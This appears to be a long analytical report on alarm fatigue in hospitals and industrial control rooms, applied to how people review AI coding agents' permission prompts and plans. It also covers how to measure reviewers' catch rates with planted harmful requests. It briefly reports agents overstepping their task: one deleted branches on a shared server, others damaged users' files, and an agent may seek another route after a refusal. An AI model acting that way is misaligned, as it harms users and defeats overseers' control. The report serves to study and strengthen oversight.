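Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Monitors at the 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour.

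Four nurse-scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even a patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, measured how nurses responded, which that study did not. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They classed an alarm as non-actionable if it called for no treatment or consultation, even when the monitor was right. Such alarms made up 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward.

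The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window, and counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time to answer 90% | Ward: median response | Ward: time to answer 90% |
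|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

With heavy exposure to alarms, the median response time in intensive care rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower, and nurses left some alarms for an hour. The ward pattern looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to answer quickly than like general tiredness.

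The rows for 80 or more alarms are based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the differences between the two higher-exposure groups were not statistically significant. Patients whose monitors alarm constantly may also need more care, and the sample was too small to adjust for this. A nurse who has repeatedly checked on a wriggling baby may also have learned that the baby's movement often sets off the alarm.

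The same hospital's next study suggests that such learning can be accurate. Its researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients over 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes to respond on average, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. The nurses could somehow tell which alarms mattered, though 50 is a small sample for judging how reliably they could do so.

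Nurses in that study responded faster if they had only one patient, which fits the idea that competing work slows responses. They also responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, which fits the idea that nurses learn to distrust alarms. Responses became a little slower with each hour of the shift. Tiredness could explain this, but so could the extra time nurses had had to learn which of their patients' alarms to discount.

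*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports similar sorting in a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms. The researchers filmed the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours, during which the equipment raised almost 6,000 critical alarms. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room.

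Many of these alarms ended before anyone could have walked to the infant, since the typical alarm for low blood oxygen lasted ten seconds and the typical alarm for a slow heart rate lasted six. (Alarms were also short in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, from 2026.) Nurses received every critical alarm on their handheld devices, and they considered it alongside what they knew about the infant before deciding whether to go. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted, and nurses came faster for unstable infants.

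*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles and found reports of headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and indifference. In one article, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led them to silence or ignore alarms. The review is good evidence that alarms make the job harder, but weaker evidence of how much they slow nurses down, because much of it relies on nurses' own accounts and the reviewers included studies regardless of quality.

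Responding to alarms also takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working hours, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020). That is half of the 70% utilisation above which supervisors of simulated vehicles did worse, and it doesn't include the nurse's other work.

### Limits in control rooms

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have gone further than hospitals by using numerical benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can manage. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial companies, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, also sets a target of about one every ten minutes, and lists two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over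 long periods. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

The best-known accident behind these limits is the July 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the last 11 minutes before it, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator. The alarms came every few seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose each fault. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1972 study in which, when seven alarms came up at once, skilled operators appeared never to use more than four, and often only one.

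Milford Haven shows that 25 alarms a minute is far too many, but not that 13 an hour is, so the limits for steady operation are better read as engineering judgement than as measured thresholds. They are still useful for comparison. The intensive-care nurse with two patients hears about 16 alarms an hour, above the ISA-18.2 maximum of 12. For a reviewer who takes two minutes per request, the 70% limit allows 21 requests an hour. An operator's alarm may need more work than an approval request, so the industrial limit doesn't transfer directly, but it does suggest that 21 is high.

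Engineers also tend to assume that the person will respond. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, criticises safety studies that credit an operator's response with making a plant ten times safer, often without real justification. An organisation makes the same assumption if it lists "human approval" as a safeguard without having measured how often reviewers catch problems.

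### Does cutting alarms improve the response?

Cutting the number of alarms is fairly easy. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* (Meng'anyi, Omondi and Muiva, 2017) describes several American projects. One reduced alarms per bed by 46% by changing patients' electrodes daily, and another halved the number of alarms on a ward by raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats a minute. But neither figure measures whether nurses responded better to the alarms that remained.

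Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, measured how often staff addressed alarms under two monitor settings. They put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated unit with three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor, and gave them other jobs such as phoning the pharmacy. Half the participants faced 18 alarms under the default settings. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had adjusted the monitor to the patient and removed seven alarms that needed no action. Participants addressed 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the adjusted settings.

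This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants addressed about 12 alarms on average with the default settings and between nine and ten with the adjusted ones. Only eight alarms in either version needed action, so participants using the default settings could have dealt with all eight and skipped only alarms that needed no action. The error rates are better evidence. Participants mishandled 9.5% of the alarms they addressed under the default settings and 2.6% under the adjusted ones.

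Shanmugham and colleagues also found that participants who reported a higher workload addressed a smaller share of alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation combines both groups, so some of it may reflect the difference between the two settings.

Override rates can mislead in the same way. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without paying any more attention than before. A fair test would compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

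Training helps a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and still only 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor.

### From alarms to approval requests

Slow responses are the usual sign of alarm fatigue in hospitals, but they would not reveal it in someone who reviews an AI agent's approval requests. A nurse who assumes an alarm is probably nothing responds more slowly, and ignoring it leaves the patient untreated. A reviewer who makes the same assumption about a request approves it faster, which is more dangerous than ignoring it because an ignored request only leaves the agent waiting.

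Drug warnings are a closer parallel to an agent's approval requests than bedside alarms are, because they appear while a clinician is prescribing and the clinician can dismiss them with a click. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these warnings. Once they had overridden a warning, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Many of those overrides may have been correct, just as many approvals may be correct when people approve 93% of an agent's requests.

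Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. A developer who wants the agent to finish its task is in much the same position, and approving the agent's request is the quickest way to get back to work.

The arithmetic of rare dangers applies unchanged to agents. It may understate the problem, because many permission rules flag every action of a given type, such as any shell command, whether or not it shows any sign of danger. A reviewer then faces something like the last row of the first table, where one request in 200 is dangerous.

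Reviewers may not be able to sort requests as well as the nurses in Philadelphia sorted alarms. A nurse knows the patient and has more reason to respond if an alarm keeps sounding. A dangerous command may look much like the 20 safe ones before it, and the reviewer gets no second warning while deciding. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that showing reviewers the evidence behind a request would help, if they have time to read it.

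Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeated alerts. An agent's permission system can do this by reusing an earlier approval, but it is hard to decide what counts as a repeat. A reminder about the same vaccine for the same patient concerns the same decision each time, but a delete command that was harmless in a temporary folder can destroy a project when the agent runs it elsewhere.

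## How well people review agents' actions, and how to measure it

An approval rate does not show how often reviewers catch harmful requests. To measure that, researchers can plant a harmful request and see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment of this kind.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

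The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

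Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds very little to an automated reviewer, at least for commands like these.

Human testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Frequent breaks alone would therefore probably not have raised the catch rate far above 17%.

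With so many testers, the sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. A bigger doubt is that the testers may not have behaved like people at work. They had little to lose if a command destroyed something, and a developer protecting her own database would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many commands, they would still miss more than half.

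Anthropic was also testing its own product. It does not say how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Excessive refusal probably does not explain auto mode's lead, since auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on employees' work. But Anthropic conceded at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps will not make them safe, but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

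Testing each person with only one planted command also cannot show whether every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, an organisation could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well.

People have done much better in other conditions. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approving an agent's actions each saw seven requests that went beyond the task. They approved 96 of the 238, a catch rate of about 60%. Seeing seven bad requests in one session may keep reviewers more suspicious than seeing only one. Because no single catch rate applies to all human review, an organisation has to measure its own for its staffing plan.

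### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents before it starts work. These figures don't establish that people ignore prompts but read plans.

Suppose 10,000 requests include 50 dangerous ones. An attentive reviewer refuses all 50, along with 250 harmless requests that she doesn't want. A careless reviewer refuses 300 at random and so stops one or two of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so the evidence of carelessness comes from the planted commands.

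The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users often reject a plan to give instructions, such as to use a different library or make a smaller change. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems.

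Even so, a plan is probably a better unit of review than a command, because one decision covers many actions and comes while the user is still thinking about the task. A plan is also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let actions through automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains.

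Users seem to want larger units too. Of 21 experienced users in a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may do something she didn't think she had agreed to. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer would probably approve a plan worded that way, so a prompt that named the server would be the last chance to notice a misunderstanding. Approving plans reduces the number of decisions people have to make, but they still need to check the few actions that could do serious damage.

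### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

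Anthropic sees this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, as more freedom for the agent without much more intervention. Both readings are fair, since the rate of intervention nearly doubled but experienced users still did not intervene in nine turns out of ten.

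Interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who had stopped approving individual actions also had more reason to interrupt, since they could no longer refuse an action when prompted. Users with 750 sessions are those who kept using the agent, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

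Longer turns are also harder to watch in full. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few users probably watched those from beginning to end.

### Finished work that looks right

A reviewer may also have to judge work the agent has already completed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

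Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The stages of their work show that they were active even in the tasks where they failed.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
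| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off was between running any check and running a check that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

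In five tasks, participants produced the revealing evidence but didn't see what it meant. Agents have a similar weakness. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

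Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. An organisation therefore cannot find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Feedback seems to have helped, though practice may account for some of the improvement. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which a reviewer has less reason to suspect in an ordinary week. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This hints that vigilance fades quickly, but the second figure comes from just six people.

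The average also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in the hardest task.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a user has to pursue her own goal, judge each request and keep track of a plan that changes as the agent works, with far more text than she can read. She therefore takes shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at the skills she needs to spot its mistakes. They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals teach the agent to produce whatever a tired person will approve.

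They reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions. They also reject the idea that better explanations will be enough, since a tired reviewer may not read them and a fluent explanation can make her too trusting.

The evidence fits the first part of this argument well. The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was lower later in the session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The worry about training is also reasonable. If testers approve 86% of dangerous commands, a developer who counts approvals as successes would reward most of those commands.

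There is less support for a lasting loss of skill. If using agents eroded people's judgement, heavy users should have missed more silent defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no association with experience of agentic tools. Programming skill did matter, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it compared different people at one point in time. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure both their catch rate and how well they do the work without AI.

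Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, put more of the blame on the system around the reviewer. (Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent.) They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. Companies tend to supply a pause button or an approval prompt and neglect the rest.

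Their main example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. The agent had to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. It used only one fly, but its answer happened to fall within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only by reviewing the agent's work. Such a review can take a long time. In another of their examples, five agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

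The Python study supports Passi and Singh on the role of knowledge, since participants could see, edit and test the code, and those who understood programming better caught more. Anthropic's experiment is harder for them to explain. The testers could refuse the command, which was clearly dangerous, but most approved it anyway. Lack of attention or motivation must be part of the explanation, and a clearer screen may not fix either. Passi and Singh do ask employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, but fieldwork like theirs cannot show how much these measures would raise the catch rate.

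### Measures of oversight capacity

An organisation can collect several measures of its own reviewers, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long the oldest open request has waited | Someone who approves everything at once keeps the queue empty |
| Time per request | Time from opening a request to deciding | The request may be open while the reviewer does something else |
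| Refusal and edit rates | Share of requests that reviewers refuse or change | How many of the approved requests were harmful |
| Time to acknowledge | Time from an alert until someone confirms seeing it | Whether that person has understood the problem |
| Time to competent control | Time from an alert until someone understands the situation and can stop or redirect the agent | Real emergencies are rare, and people in drills are unusually alert |
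| Planted errors | Share of deliberately harmful requests that reviewers stop | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

Queue age is more revealing than the average response time, which usually counts only answered requests. If a reviewer answers nine requests in a minute each and leaves a tenth unanswered from Friday evening until Monday morning, the average is one minute, but the queue age is more than two days.

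Time per request is most useful for spotting reviews that were too fast to be careful. At 250 words a minute, a 100-word request takes 24 seconds to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. But a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. In the Python study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 where they didn't, but some of the difference was presumably time spent making the fix. They also spent more of the successful tasks not typing, so software that tracks keystrokes might have marked the best reviews as idle time.

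A falling refusal rate can mean that reviewers are tired or that the agent has improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a refusal may not prevent anything, because the agent can look for another way to the same result. When people watch an agent rather than approve its actions, the approval rate may mean nothing. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw a web agent through a playback of its actions, and letting the playback continue counted as approval, whether they agreed or weren't paying attention.

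The two response times can differ a great deal. Say an engineer acknowledges an alert from her phone after two minutes, then needs another 20 to reach a computer, log in and work out which agent is misbehaving. Her time to acknowledge is two minutes, but her time to competent control is 22, and the agent may be doing damage throughout. An organisation can measure time to competent control by staging a fault in a test copy of the system and timing how long someone takes to make the right intervention.

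### How many planted errors are enough?

Only planted errors directly measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests. The harness shows the reviewer a harmful request and discards it regardless of her decision. It should also plant some harmless requests that look alarming, to identify reviewers who refuse anything unfamiliar. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a useful model for comparing approval screens. Its 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge both unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of the screens presented the same facts in different arrangements.

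If *p* is the catch rate and *n* the number of planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

The intervals below come from Wilson's method, a refinement that works better for small samples.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
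| 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many planted errors. Comparing two rates takes more still. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% by day to 60% at night, an organisation would need about 80 planted errors for each period. If a reviewer handles 160 requests in a shift and one in 100 contains a planted error, collecting 80 takes 50 shifts. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but reviewers would start to expect them, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the real one.

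These intervals also assume that the results are independent. Forty planted errors shared among four reviewers are weaker evidence about a large team than 40 shared among 40 reviewers, because one very good or very careless person can shift the result.

With enough data, an organisation can estimate its oversight capacity, as defined earlier, by grouping the results by load. Suppose someone is always on duty and the organisation wants a correct decision in time on at least 80% of harmful requests. With up to ten requests an hour, reviewers answer 95% in time and catch 36 of 40 planted errors, so they decide correctly and in time on about 86% of harmful requests. With ten to 20 an hour, they answer 90% in time and catch 28 of 40, which gives 63%. On these invented figures, capacity is about ten requests an hour. But the uncertainty interval for the lower load runs from 73% to 91%, so even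 ten may be too many. With the same results, the organisation would need a little over 150 planted errors for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

Reviewers may reasonably resent being tested with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the practice, acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure rather than review well. They suggest giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a change of task or retraining.

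The results could also change how an organisation classifies its agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for banks and similar firms, proposes that a system should count as one where people approve every material action only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes refuse them. It suggests occasionally injecting incorrect proposals to measure what share of them reviewers catch. If the logs show reflexive approval, the firm would have to classify the agent one level higher on the autonomy scale, as one that handles whole tasks by itself and asks for help when unsure, even if its settings still require a person to approve every action.

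## How response changes at night, at weekends and with fewer staff

Three things change out of hours: fewer people are on duty, they take longer to reach a problem, and they may judge it less well because they are tired or have just woken up. An organisation that compares its reviewers' catch rates by day and by night may find a lower rate at night without learning which change caused it. Each change needs a different remedy. Adding a second night reviewer shortens the queue but doesn't help much if both reviewers are too tired to judge well, and better remote access doesn't help if the reviewer is asleep.

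The largest studies come from hospitals, which treat patients around the clock and record every death.

### Cardiac arrests by hour and day

Peberdy and colleagues (2008) examined 86,748 cardiac arrests among adults in American hospitals. When the arrest happened between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., 14.7% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.8% during the day and evening. Daytime and evening survival was lower at weekends (17.4%) than on weekdays (20.6%), while at night the day of the week made almost no difference. VCU News (2008) reports that survival was still lower at night and at weekends after the researchers accounted for many differences between patients, arrests and hospitals.

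*Trends in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Nights and Weekends* (Ofoma, Basnet and colleagues, 2018) covers 151,071 arrests at 470 American hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Off-hours, defined as weekday nights and whole weekends, make up 52.4% of the week, and 52.4% of the arrests happened then. Arrests were therefore about as frequent in off-hours as when hospitals were best staffed.

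Survival after cardiac arrest improved a great deal from 2000 to 2014, but it remained lower for arrests that happened off-hours. In 2014, after adjustment for risk, 25.2% of patients survived to leave hospital after an arrest in regular hours, compared with 21.9% after an arrest off-hours. The gap narrowed from 4.1 percentage points in 2000 to 3.3 in 2014, but this change could be due to chance.

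The immediate response off-hours nearly caught up with that in regular hours. In 2000, 56.1% of patients survived the resuscitation itself in regular hours and 46.9% off-hours, but by 2014 the figures were 71.0% and 68.2%. Most of the remaining survival gap came from the days afterwards. Hospitals seem to have learned to get a competent team to the bedside at night without making the rest of the night's care as good as the day's, unless the off-hours patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed.

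Slow arrival also explains little of the difference in survival in *Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day*, a 2026 study of a single hospital. The odds of death were 1.75 times as high in the afternoon and at night as in the morning, and twice as high at weekends as on weekdays. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how long the resuscitation team took to arrive, which itself had no detectable effect. The estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of delay. The researchers recommend more off-hours staff so that resuscitation starts sooner, but their figures only weakly support this.

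### Are weekend patients sicker?

Patients admitted to hospital at a weekend are more likely to die than those admitted on a weekday. Researchers call this the weekend effect, and British ministers blamed it on a shortage of senior doctors.

Aldridge, Bion and colleagues tested whether a shortage of specialists explains the higher death rate among weekend admissions in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* (2016). They asked specialists at 115 hospital trusts how many hours they had spent on emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June 2014. The typical trust provided 48% as many specialist hours per emergency admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and deprivation, the odds of death were 10% higher for weekend admissions than for weekday admissions. If missing specialists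 were the cause, the trusts with the largest Sunday shortfalls should have had the largest weekend effects, but the correlation between the two was practically zero (−0.04).

This is good evidence against a simple link between specialist staffing and deaths, but it doesn't rule out an effect of staffing. No trust was as well staffed on the Sunday as on the Wednesday, and 90% had a ratio below 0.7, so the study mostly compared poorly covered Sundays with one another. Only 45% of the specialists replied to the survey, which left out nurses.

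*Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* (Sun, Girling and colleagues, 2018) compared weekend and weekday admissions at a large Birmingham hospital over four years. The emergency department saw about the same number of people each day of the week, but the hospital admitted 91 emergency patients a day at weekends and 120 on weekdays. Most of the difference was due to fewer referrals from family doctors. Weekend admissions included fewer mild cases, so those patients were sicker on average.

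For the 90% of patients with a full set of vital signs on record, the odds of death were 1.07 times as high at weekends as on weekdays. Adjusting for a score based on those signs cut the ratio to 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But across all 163,128 admissions, the ratio was still 1.08 after every adjustment. Much of the difference came from patients who had no score and had not gone to intensive care, whose odds of death before adjustment were 1.88 times as high at weekends. Sicker weekend patients therefore explain a large part of the weekend effect in Birmingham, but perhaps not all of it. This may vary by country. In *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality*, a 13-year Slovak study, the odds were still 1.31 times as high at weekends after adjustment.

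People may leave an agent longer or riskier tasks overnight than they give it during the day, so more incidents at night would not prove that the night reviewers are worse. An organisation comparing its day and night oversight can avoid this problem by planting the same harmful requests in both periods.

### Nurse staffing, shift by shift

Comparing well-staffed and badly staffed shifts in the same hospital isolates the effect of staffing better than comparing days of the week does. *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison using 197,961 admissions and 176,696 eight-hour shifts at one large American medical centre. A commercial system estimated how many hours of nursing each unit's patients needed on each shift. The study counted a shift as below target if registered nurses worked at least eight hours fewer than the estimate,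 roughly one nurse short.

Each shift with below-target staffing that a patient experienced was associated with a 2% higher risk of death (95% interval 1% to 3%). The researchers adjusted for factors including age, diagnosis, 29 other conditions, the type of unit and time in intensive care. If the effect compounds, ten such shifts would correspond to a risk about 22% higher. Each shift with unusually high patient turnover, when nurses handle many admissions, transfers and discharges, was associated with a 4% higher risk.

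The hospital was not always shortest of staff at night.

| | Day | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-target shifts, intensive care | 13.7% | 14.8% | 29.7% |
| Below-target shifts, general wards | 15.6% | 19.7% | 6.8% |
| High-turnover shifts, all units | 14.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

General wards had far fewer nurses at night, but they also needed far fewer, so they missed their targets less often than by day. In intensive care, the need hardly fell at night, and shortages were about twice as common as by day. The number of people on duty therefore has to be judged against their workload, which is why the earlier queue formulas use utilisation rather than headcount.

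Being one nurse short could raise the risk because patients wait longer or because hurried nurses miss things, and the study does not show which. It also covers a single hospital, and the researchers did not know which patients had asked not to be resuscitated. Still, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an English study of 138,133 patients, found something very similar. Each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average was associated with a 3% higher risk of death. Both low and high numbers of nursing assistants were associated with higher mortality, which suggests that less qualified staff are not a simple substitute for registered nurses.

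Much larger effects deserve suspicion. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 183,085 patients in Catalonia, reports a 59% lower risk of death where staffing met more than 90% of patients' needs. The study compares different patients at one point in time. Sicker patients need more nursing hours, so the same number of nurses covers a smaller share of their needs. Some of the difference in risk probably comes from how sick the patients were.

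### Tired, or just woken

A reviewer at 3 a.m. may have been awake all day or may have just woken up, and these two states harm judgement in different ways.

Dawson and Reid's *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997) compared 40 people's hand-eye coordination when they stayed awake and when they drank alcohol. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours at midnight. The test was tracking a moving target, not reading shell commands, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how well a tired reviewer would do.

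Night work is less harmful when people have slept. Lockley and colleagues, in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (2004), recorded the eye movements of 20 junior doctors on two schedules. Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the doctors' attention lapsed 0.69 times an hour on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, and 0.33 times an hour on one without them. Both rates cover the same hours of the night, so shorter shifts and more sleep probably explain the difference. A lapse of attention does not always lead to a wrong decision, but someone overseeing an agent cannot notice much during one.

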